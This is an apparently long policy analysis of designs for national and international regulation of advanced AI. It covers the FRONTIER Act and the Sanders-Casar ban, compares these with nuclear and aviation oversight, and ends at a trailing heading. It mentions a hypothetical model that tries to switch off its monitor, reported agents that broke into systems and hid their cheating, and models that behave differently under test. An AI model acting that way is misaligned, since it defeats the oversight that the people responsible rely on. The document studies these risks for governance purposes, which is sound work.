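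Any bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, which would require many Republican votes. Republicans have shown some interest, in the June letter to Lutnick and in the unanimous committee vote to write the testing centre into law, but neither required them to defy the president. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill at the start of 2021. Attaching AI rules to a bill that the government cannot do without might work, as it has for the ban on trials of heritable gene editing.

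Democrats also have a reason to hesitate, because a law that let the government block dangerous models would give clear legal authority to an administration they already accuse of overreach under ambiguous powers. Trump's term runs until January 2029. The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power to restrict models if it came with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Those safeguards would also be Trump's strongest reasons to veto a bill. He would lose very little by signing a law that only repeated the Accord, since it would bind the companies without limiting his own discretion.

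## Designs for a national regulator of advanced AI

The American government can already stop the sale of an AI model, but it has no agency whose main task is deciding when to do so. Lawyers began designing such an agency years before there was much AI to regulate, and in 2026 members of Congress put similar ideas into bills. The designs differ in what brings a company under the rules, who decides, what has to be proved, and what happens if approval is refused.

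To see how the designs differ, suppose a company called Halden has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Halden has earned $8 billion in revenue over the past three years and spent $12 billion on AI. In its own tests, the model found software flaws faster than any model on sale, and in 2 of 1,000 long tasks it tried to switch off the program monitoring it. Halden thinks its safeguards are good enough and wants to release the model in three weeks.

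### Academic designs

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed the mildest design in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). His main worry was that the government lacked expertise. Road safety officials, for example, had to call in NASA engineers to find out whether software was making Toyota cars accelerate by themselves. Calo's commission would bring experts together to advise other agencies, legislators and courts. It would not write rules, at least at first, so Halden could release its model on schedule. The Commerce Department's testing centre now does much the same job for AI models.

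The lawyer Matthew Scherer went further in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe, though companies could still sell uncertified ones. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, but the makers and sellers of an uncertified system would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. A victim could recover the full amount from any one of them.

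Halden probably could not get a certificate in three weeks, so it would have to choose between waiting and accepting the greater liability. This design uses what the company knows about its own model, since a company that privately expected trouble would be more likely to wait. As with any liability rule, though, the threat is weakest for the largest disasters. Small firms might also be unable to insure an uncertified product, which would make the voluntary certificate nearly compulsory for them.

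In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that could keep the riskiest algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. The agency would first sort algorithms by how well people could predict and explain them. Tutt's illustrative scale runs from simple fixed instructions, through "black box" systems, to self-improving algorithms, which he labelled "singularity". Halden's model would be at least a black box, and Halden could not sell it without approval.

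Tutt's design puts the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the manufacturer's evidence inadequate. She did not have to prove that it caused birth defects. However, drug approval controls sales, so a similar rule for AI would not stop Halden from using its model internally to build the next one.

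Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, objects to such approval rules. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, that policies based on worst-case scenarios prevent the best cases, and that courts and existing consumer law can deal with harms as they appear. This argument is good for most software but weak for irreversible harm, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. Tutt's classes partly address Thierer's objection, since most algorithms would need no approval, although officials would have to put each one in the right class.

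In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a way around the government's lack of expertise. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to act as regulators. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's targets, and could pay enough to keep their staff.

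Under this plan, Halden's regulator might demand changes before the release, and Halden might respond by hiring a more lenient one. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences from regulators that miss their targets. That could work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough to produce statistics. For catastrophic risks from AI, the government would have to judge regulators by tests and near misses, because it could not wait for a catastrophe to show which ones were failing.

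### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* notes that it covers one part of a broader draft they had released earlier. Like Hadfield and Clark's plan, the act relies on government-licensed private bodies, but it gives a cabinet member the power to stop a model.

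The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Larger developers have more duties. A developer is "large" if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It is "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Halden is in the "very large" tier.

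Halden could release its model without approval. Once the bill's duties were in force, though, it would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on the model by the day of release. It would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would see Halden's unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether Halden's precautions were adequate. If the verifier recommended changes, Halden would have 14 days to reply, and the verifier would then have 7 days to judge the reply.

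Precautions are adequate under the bill if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A more useful model may therefore lawfully be more dangerous. The bill does not define benefits, so Halden could argue that staying ahead of China is one.

The verifier cannot block a release. If it decides that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, sale or internal use. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic only if the model threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as the model giving help with weapons that is not publicly available, or evading its developer's control. Halden's model might meet this test because of its hacking ability, but the Secretary would need evidence.

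An emergency order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. Halden first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. Halden has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and bears the burden of justifying the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
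4. A final order needs a written finding of fact and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk, though officials could still try to justify it on other grounds, such as the theft of American technology.

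The bill would have given Anthropic only limited protection. Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the government could have imposed them under a single provisional order and lifted them before any judge considered the evidence. Congress would at least have received a copy of the order and its preliminary basis within three days.

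Officials would also see more than they could act on. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident involve no actual harm, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. But Halden might not have to report its model's two attempts to disable the monitor, because the bill excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

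The strongest objection to the verifiers is that the companies they check could capture them. Halden would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly study of whether verifiers are still independent, and it lets the under secretary revoke licences. It also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may help them get insurance but removes the threat of lawsuits that Scherer's design relies on.

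If there were enough AI verifiers, Congress could improve on this by having the under secretary assign them at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their findings. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment that applied these measures to pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported that pollution was just under the legal limit when it was actually higher. Auditors working under the new measures were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less.

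The government's side of the scheme looks thin, a complaint that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes in its title. The bill sets out the under secretary's post in its list of definitions and leaves the appointment to the Secretary of Commerce. It provides no budget, and the fees it authorises are meant to cover only the register of developers. The office would not be an independent safety regulator, because the Commerce Department also promotes American business and the Secretary could issue or lift an order against the under secretary's advice.

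The under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25, and the law would not apply to them. A threshold that can only rise spares small firms from new burdens, but it is based on the assumption that danger grows with the size of the training run.

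The revenue test would also miss a company that spent billions on a powerful model but sold nothing, since it would not count as a "large" developer. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company worth about $32 billion. A company with no sales would not need a risk plan or an audit, although it would have to report incidents and the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

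The bill would also replace state laws on these subjects, including California's, as the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office confirms. The bill doesn't delay this change, but it would give developers a year to publish their plans. Unless Congress changed the timing, companies could have fewer duties in the first months after the bill passed than they have now.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

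Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill on September 23, 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would begin immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

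The threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so the pause would cover even new models no larger than one released three years earlier. Halden could not have trained its model during the pause. Afterwards, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would have to get a charter from the department, submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release.

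The penalties resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as legal action to permanently dissolve a company. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

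The length of the pause would depend on how fast the government could build a department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and its central rule on mortgages took effect in January 2014. At that pace, the pause would last three and a half years. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked AI could rush out weak rules to end it sooner.

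Companies that expect regulation to cost them money normally want the regulator delayed. Under this bill's pause, they could not resume their most valuable work until the regulator was running. This would help by giving them a strong reason to press Congress for its budget and staff, though they would have just as much reason to press for lenient rules.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice* objects that the federal government has managed complicated institutions poorly, citing losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak. It concedes that these comparisons do not prove an AI regulator would fail. Its other objection, that politicians would decide which systems could proceed, is stronger after the dispute over Fable 5. But a president already has much of that power, and published rules might make it harder to abuse.

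Opponents of a pause also argue that China would keep developing AI. Casar acknowledged, according to Roll Call, that some people in the industry reject a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders wants such an agreement and compares it to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The comparison does not really support pausing before an agreement, because Reagan kept his missiles until the treaty was signed. The argument about China is much weaker against inspections or a review of a few weeks, which would reduce American companies' lead only slightly.

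PolicySoup's *H.R. 9323 (119th)* (2026) lists another proposal for a department, introduced in June. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would instead start with a testing programme and give the responsible secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including possible nationalisation, according to Congress.wiki.

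### Whether current models would be illegal

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The best models of 2026 very probably met that definition, since they could write software, translate and answer medical questions at least as well as most people.

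By September 23 the sponsors had changed the wording. A system now had to exceed human performance across most domains, not just match it, or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The new wording still does not specify which people to compare a system with, or how to count domains.

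A leading model arguably meets the definition already if it is compared with an average adult and the domains are mainly intellectual work. It probably does not if it is compared with the best specialist in each field, or if the domains include plumbing and child care.

S. 2938 has a narrower definition, whose elements include long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. This would exclude a system that answers questions very well but cannot work for long by itself, though that limit matters less every year as more agents can run for days.

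A less noticed part of the Sanders-Casar bill, which might affect current models sooner, bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. If one such episode shows a capacity to deceive, the ban would already cover widely used models, as well as Halden's model, whether or not anyone thought it superintelligent.

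Unclear definitions are a serious problem in a criminal law because the US Constitution does not allow the government to imprison people under a law so vague that they cannot tell what it forbids. The drafters could reduce the problem by letting the department publish a list of tests and scores, and by punishing only developers who went ahead after an official warning. The numbers of operations used in both bills measure danger poorly, but an engineer can calculate them before training begins.

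### The designs side by side

| Design | What triggers it | Who decides | What somebody must prove | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calo | A request for advice | Nobody; the commission advises | Nothing | The release goes ahead |
| Scherer | The company's application | Certifying agency | The company: the system is safe | The company may sell, with greater liability |
| Tutt | Sale of a high-risk algorithm | Approval agency | The company: it is safe and effective | The company may not sell |
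| Hadfield and Clark | Work in a regulated field | Licensed private regulator | The company: it meets the regulator's rules | Penalties, or a change of regulator |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger developers | Secretary of Commerce | The government: a catastrophe is imminent | Temporary suspension, renewable every 90 days |
| Sanders-Casar bill | 10^25 operations | Department of AI | The company: it meets the department's rules | No release; prison or dissolution for violations |

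Halden's case would probably depend on who bears the burden of proof. If neither side can show whether the model is safe, the FRONTIER Act would let Halden sell it, but Tutt's plan and the Sanders-Casar bill would not.

### What drug, nuclear and aviation regulators can measure

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an AI agency like those that oversee nuclear energy and aircraft, and Tutt took his model from medicine. Regulators in those fields can ask companies for proof because engineers and doctors largely agree on what to measure.

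A drug is a fixed substance that patients take at a known dose for a stated illness. If it causes a serious side effect with probability p, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none suffers the side effect, officials can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000.

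Suppose Halden retrains its model and sees no attempt to disable the monitor in 1,000 new tasks. By the same formula, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a million customer tasks a day would include about 3,000 attempts. To show that the rate was below one in a million, Halden would need about three million tasks without an attempt.

A rich company could run that many automated tests, at least for short tasks. But the formula holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is harder to ensure. Unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested and act differently. Attackers will search for requests that the testers missed. Halden may also update its model every few weeks, while a drug company sells the same molecule for decades.

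Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for regulators to estimate their frequency from past cases. Instead, engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each pump or valve fails, and combine the figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The estimates can be badly wrong if engineers leave out a sequence, but they know the parts of a reactor and how heat moves through it. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a large AI model can fail.

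Aviation rules require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a new aircraft for that long before approving it, so designers use independent backups. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Halden cannot multiply failure rates in this way if it uses one AI model to watch another, because models trained on similar data may miss the same problems.

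A regulator can fail even with good measurements. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Software that relied on a single sensor then repeatedly pushed down the noses of two of the planes, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would at least work for a separate company from the one they check.

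An AI regulator can already test reliably how good a model is at hacking, how often known tricks defeat its safeguards, and how well its developer protects it from theft. These tests can justify delaying a release or limiting who gets the model, but they cannot yet show that a highly capable model is safe. An agency required to certify such models as safe would therefore have to reject nearly every applicant or lower its standard of proof.

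### Legal limits in the United States

American courts are suspicious of laws that require people to get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, justify any ban and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Whether these requirements apply to AI depends on whether a model or its output counts as speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it accepted that the government has more room to regulate what code does.

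The case for protecting a model's weights as speech is weaker, since no person can read them. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but the question is still open. An approval rule based on a model's hacking ability would have a much better chance of surviving a court challenge than one based on the opinions it expresses. A court would almost certainly reject anything like China's political tests for chatbots.

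Reporting duties can raise the same issue. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A duty to disclose an accident or a test result is legally safer because the disclosure is more factual. The FRONTIER Act's limit on court review of provisional orders looks more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Judges can hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional, but they may not be able to promptly hear a claim that a particular order violates a developer's right to free speech.

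The major questions doctrine is a separate obstacle, because it requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA could not regulate tobacco as a drug, and Congress did not give the agency power over tobacco until 2009. The doctrine makes it risky to base an AI licensing system on an old law about exports or consumer protection. A new statute that plainly authorises licensing would largely avoid the problem.

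The doctrine would also make it harder for an agency to expand its powers as the technology advances. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary could set minimum standards for risk plans, but could not require permission before each release without new authority from Congress. Since 2024, courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so under the Sanders-Casar bill, judges would probably have the final say on what "superintelligence" means.

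The Administrative Procedure Act slows every design that depends on rules. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its final choice, and a court can strike the rule down if the explanation is poor. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it studied had taken about four years on average. The FRONTIER Act would require its main rules within 180 days, through the same notice-and-comment process. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and companies could sue over a rushed rule. The Secretary's emergency powers do not depend on those rules, so Halden might face a suspension before the government had set any standards for its risk plan.

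## Proposals for an international regulator

Even an American agency with every power in the Sanders-Casar bill could not stop a laboratory in Beijing or Abu Dhabi. A company can move work that one country forbids to another that allows it, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, people everywhere can run it. Accidents also cross borders. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

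Each state's fear of falling behind is harder to deal with. If two governments would both rather slow down together than race, but each fears slowing down alone, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each will slow down if it can see that the other has, and inspectors could provide that assurance. But if each would rather race even after the other had stopped, because it wants the lead more than it fears the technology, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection would not be enough then, because somebody would also have to punish the government that raced.

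An agreement between just two governments, the United States and China, would cover about nine tenths of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The United States has about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent, according to estimates reported in FinanzNachrichten's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced a similar problem in 1946, when the United Nations set up a commission to propose controls on the atomic bomb. The American proposal began with a group of advisers under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the group's leading scientist. They concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same mines, enrichment plants and reactors can serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess the intentions of the people running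 them.

The advisers therefore wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run the dangerous plants, leaving safer work to individual countries. Any enrichment plant the authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its purpose. If inspectors found one, or a government seized one of the authority's plants, other countries would have perhaps a year's warning before the government responsible had a bomb.

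President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan on June 14, 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. Under the plan, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

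Each side had reason to object to the other's order of steps. Baruch's would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Neither government did much to reassure the other. The United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll on July 1, during the talks, and that summer Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred sharing nuclear secrets even with allies. The previous August, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan that ended it.

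### The International Atomic Energy Agency

President Eisenhower revived the idea of international control in a much weaker form in December 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in July 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima. Its job was to help countries obtain civil nuclear technology and to check that they did not divert it to weapons. At first it inspected only the materials and plants that governments placed under its supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspection of all its nuclear material.

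A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample it, compare the results with the plant's records, and install seals and cameras. They plan their visits around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). They aim to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, and within a year if the country would have to enrich it first.

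Checking only the nuclear material a country declares can miss a secret weapons programme. In 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Iraq had been running one, partly at a site they visited regularly to check declared material. Since 1997 the agency has offered countries an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs for traces of uranium, but it applies only where a government accepts it.

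IAEA inspectors cannot arrest anyone or close a plant. If a government shuts them out, they report to the agency's board, which can refer the case to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 within the next decade or so. Alliances and the cost of a bomb also helped keep the number down.

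### Whether chips could play the part of uranium

Proposals for an AI inspectorate usually have it count specialised chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, because a power company would notice how much electricity they use. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. To reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer would need to run about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. With cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts.

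A bomb needs about as much uranium as it did in 1957, but the computation needed for a given level of AI ability has been falling. If it keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match a model that first took 32,000 chips with 4,000 chips two years later and 500 after four years. An inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold until it was watching universities and ordinary businesses.

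A nuclear bomb contains the uranium used to make it, so a country that keeps all its uranium under seal has no bomb. Sealing the chips used to train an AI model would not give the same assurance, because a thief can copy the finished model onto a few drives and run it on far fewer chips. Inspectors would have to catch a forbidden model during training or guard its weights indefinitely.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, since the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the run. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training to see whether each snapshot led to the next. The inspectors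 would have to trust the chips' own security. Governments would also have to agree on who could handle the snapshots, which are copies of the model, and neither the United States nor China would readily show them to the other's citizens.

The time inspectors have to find a secret project matters as much as the method they use. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each month. They will miss a project that needs a year about 28 per cent of the time (0.9^12), and one that needs three months 73 per cent of the time. An inspectorate that would work tolerably well if takeoff were slow could therefore be nearly useless if it were fast. Inspectors could track chips much as they track uranium, but only while the most dangerous models need enormous data centres, and that may soon change.

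### Forms of international body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, divides the possible tasks among four institutions: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a collaborative to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. Other writers have proposed outright bans.

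**A scientific panel** gives governments an agreed account of the facts. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose first report in 1990 helped bring about a climate treaty two years later. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote, created a similar panel for AI with 40 members. Its annual summary report is meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it.

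The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* warns mainly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which governments may get clear evidence only when it is too late to act on it. The next annual report is due before a UN meeting in May 2027. The panel also publishes shorter briefs, and it described the Hugging Face break-in about two months after it happened, which is quick for the UN.

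In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had not shown how it would stay independent of companies and governments. The panel named its donors but not the amounts they gave, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. It also warned that developers assess their own systems, yet it relied heavily on developers' evidence. Tucker and colleagues did not allege that companies or governments had captured the panel, but a government that dislikes the panel's conclusions could use these gaps as a reason to dismiss its work.

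**An inspectorate** would check developers directly. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for projects above a certain capability. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, has since asked experts to judge several models of this kind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which any training run above a set amount of computation would need audits of the model, its security and its developer's management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project. Most of those institutes cannot issue binding orders even in their own countries, so governments would first have to turn them into regulators.

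*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would write minimum standards, check whether each country's regulator enforced them, and certify the countries that passed. Member states would refuse imports that contained or depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

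Aviation already works partly this way. In 2021 the FAA found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until 2023, when Mexico had corrected the faults. Certification is easier to accept than an AI version of the IAEA because it keeps foreign inspectors out of companies' laboratories. But it relies on the threat of lost trade, and that threat is weak against the United States, which is a huge market and designs most of the chips.

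**A joint laboratory** would pool money and researchers, as twelve European governments did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954. In the mild version, it would study safety, and companies could still build models but would have to give it access to their best ones. Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a drastic version, the Multinational AGI Consortium, in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. This resembles the plan of Lilienthal's advisers, in which one authority would have done all the dangerous work, and it has the same difficulty with a country that already has a lead.

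**A treaty ban** would stop the work altogether. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would let developers do more below the limit. That goes well beyond nuclear inspection, since it would make some ordinary computer science illegal. A ban would also need a way to deal with a country that ignored it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

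### The singleton

If only one laboratory could lawfully build superintelligence, whoever ran it might gain control of everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this outcome a "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). He defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, Goertzel's AI Nanny, or even a universally shared moral code with effective means of enforcement.

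Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Political organisation has grown over thousands of years from bands to cities to nation states, and better surveillance and communication make larger units easier to govern. A sudden breakthrough could also give the first superintelligence, or its owners, enough of an advantage to take control. Supporters of a singleton point out that it would end arms races because it would have no rivals. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom added that some future invention might let a few individuals destroy whole cities cheaply. Civilisation might then survive only with strong global governance and extremely intrusive policing.

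The economist Bryan Caplan argued against world government in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past tyrannies had neighbours that outperformed them, sheltered their exiles and sometimes defeated them in war. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so Caplan feared it could last indefinitely. Bostrom accepted that a bad singleton would be a catastrophe, but thought a good one might be the only lasting protection against other catastrophes.

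The IAEA is far from a singleton, since it could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The authority Baruch proposed would have come closer, with its own plants and punishments that no great power could veto. A body that could reliably stop every state from building superintelligence would have to be stronger than any of them. If it also had the only superintelligence, nobody could correct its mistakes. A certifying body or a deal between two governments carries much less of this danger but also gives much less assurance that nobody is cheating.

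### The United Nations in September 2026

In the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Just before the debate, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. On September 22, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution.

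The next day France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and co-chair of the UN panel, said that no country could contain these risks alone. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

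The Council could in principle impose such a ban on every UN member. In 2004 it similarly required all states to pass laws banning terrorists and other private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The table gives their positions as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

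| Permanent member | Position at the September meeting |
|---|---|
| United States | No global regulator and no pause; countries should build their own expertise and share best practices |
| Russia | Humans must control AI, but each state should decide how; talks between governments, by consensus |
| China | Stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation |
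| France | Common rules within the UN and a global mechanism for governing AI |
| Britain | Governments must ensure safety and make companies transparent |

Two of the five wanted control to stay with national governments. A resolution creating an inspectorate would therefore almost certainly fail, but Amodei's narrower ban might pass because it would leave enforcement to each state.

### China's warnings about loss of control

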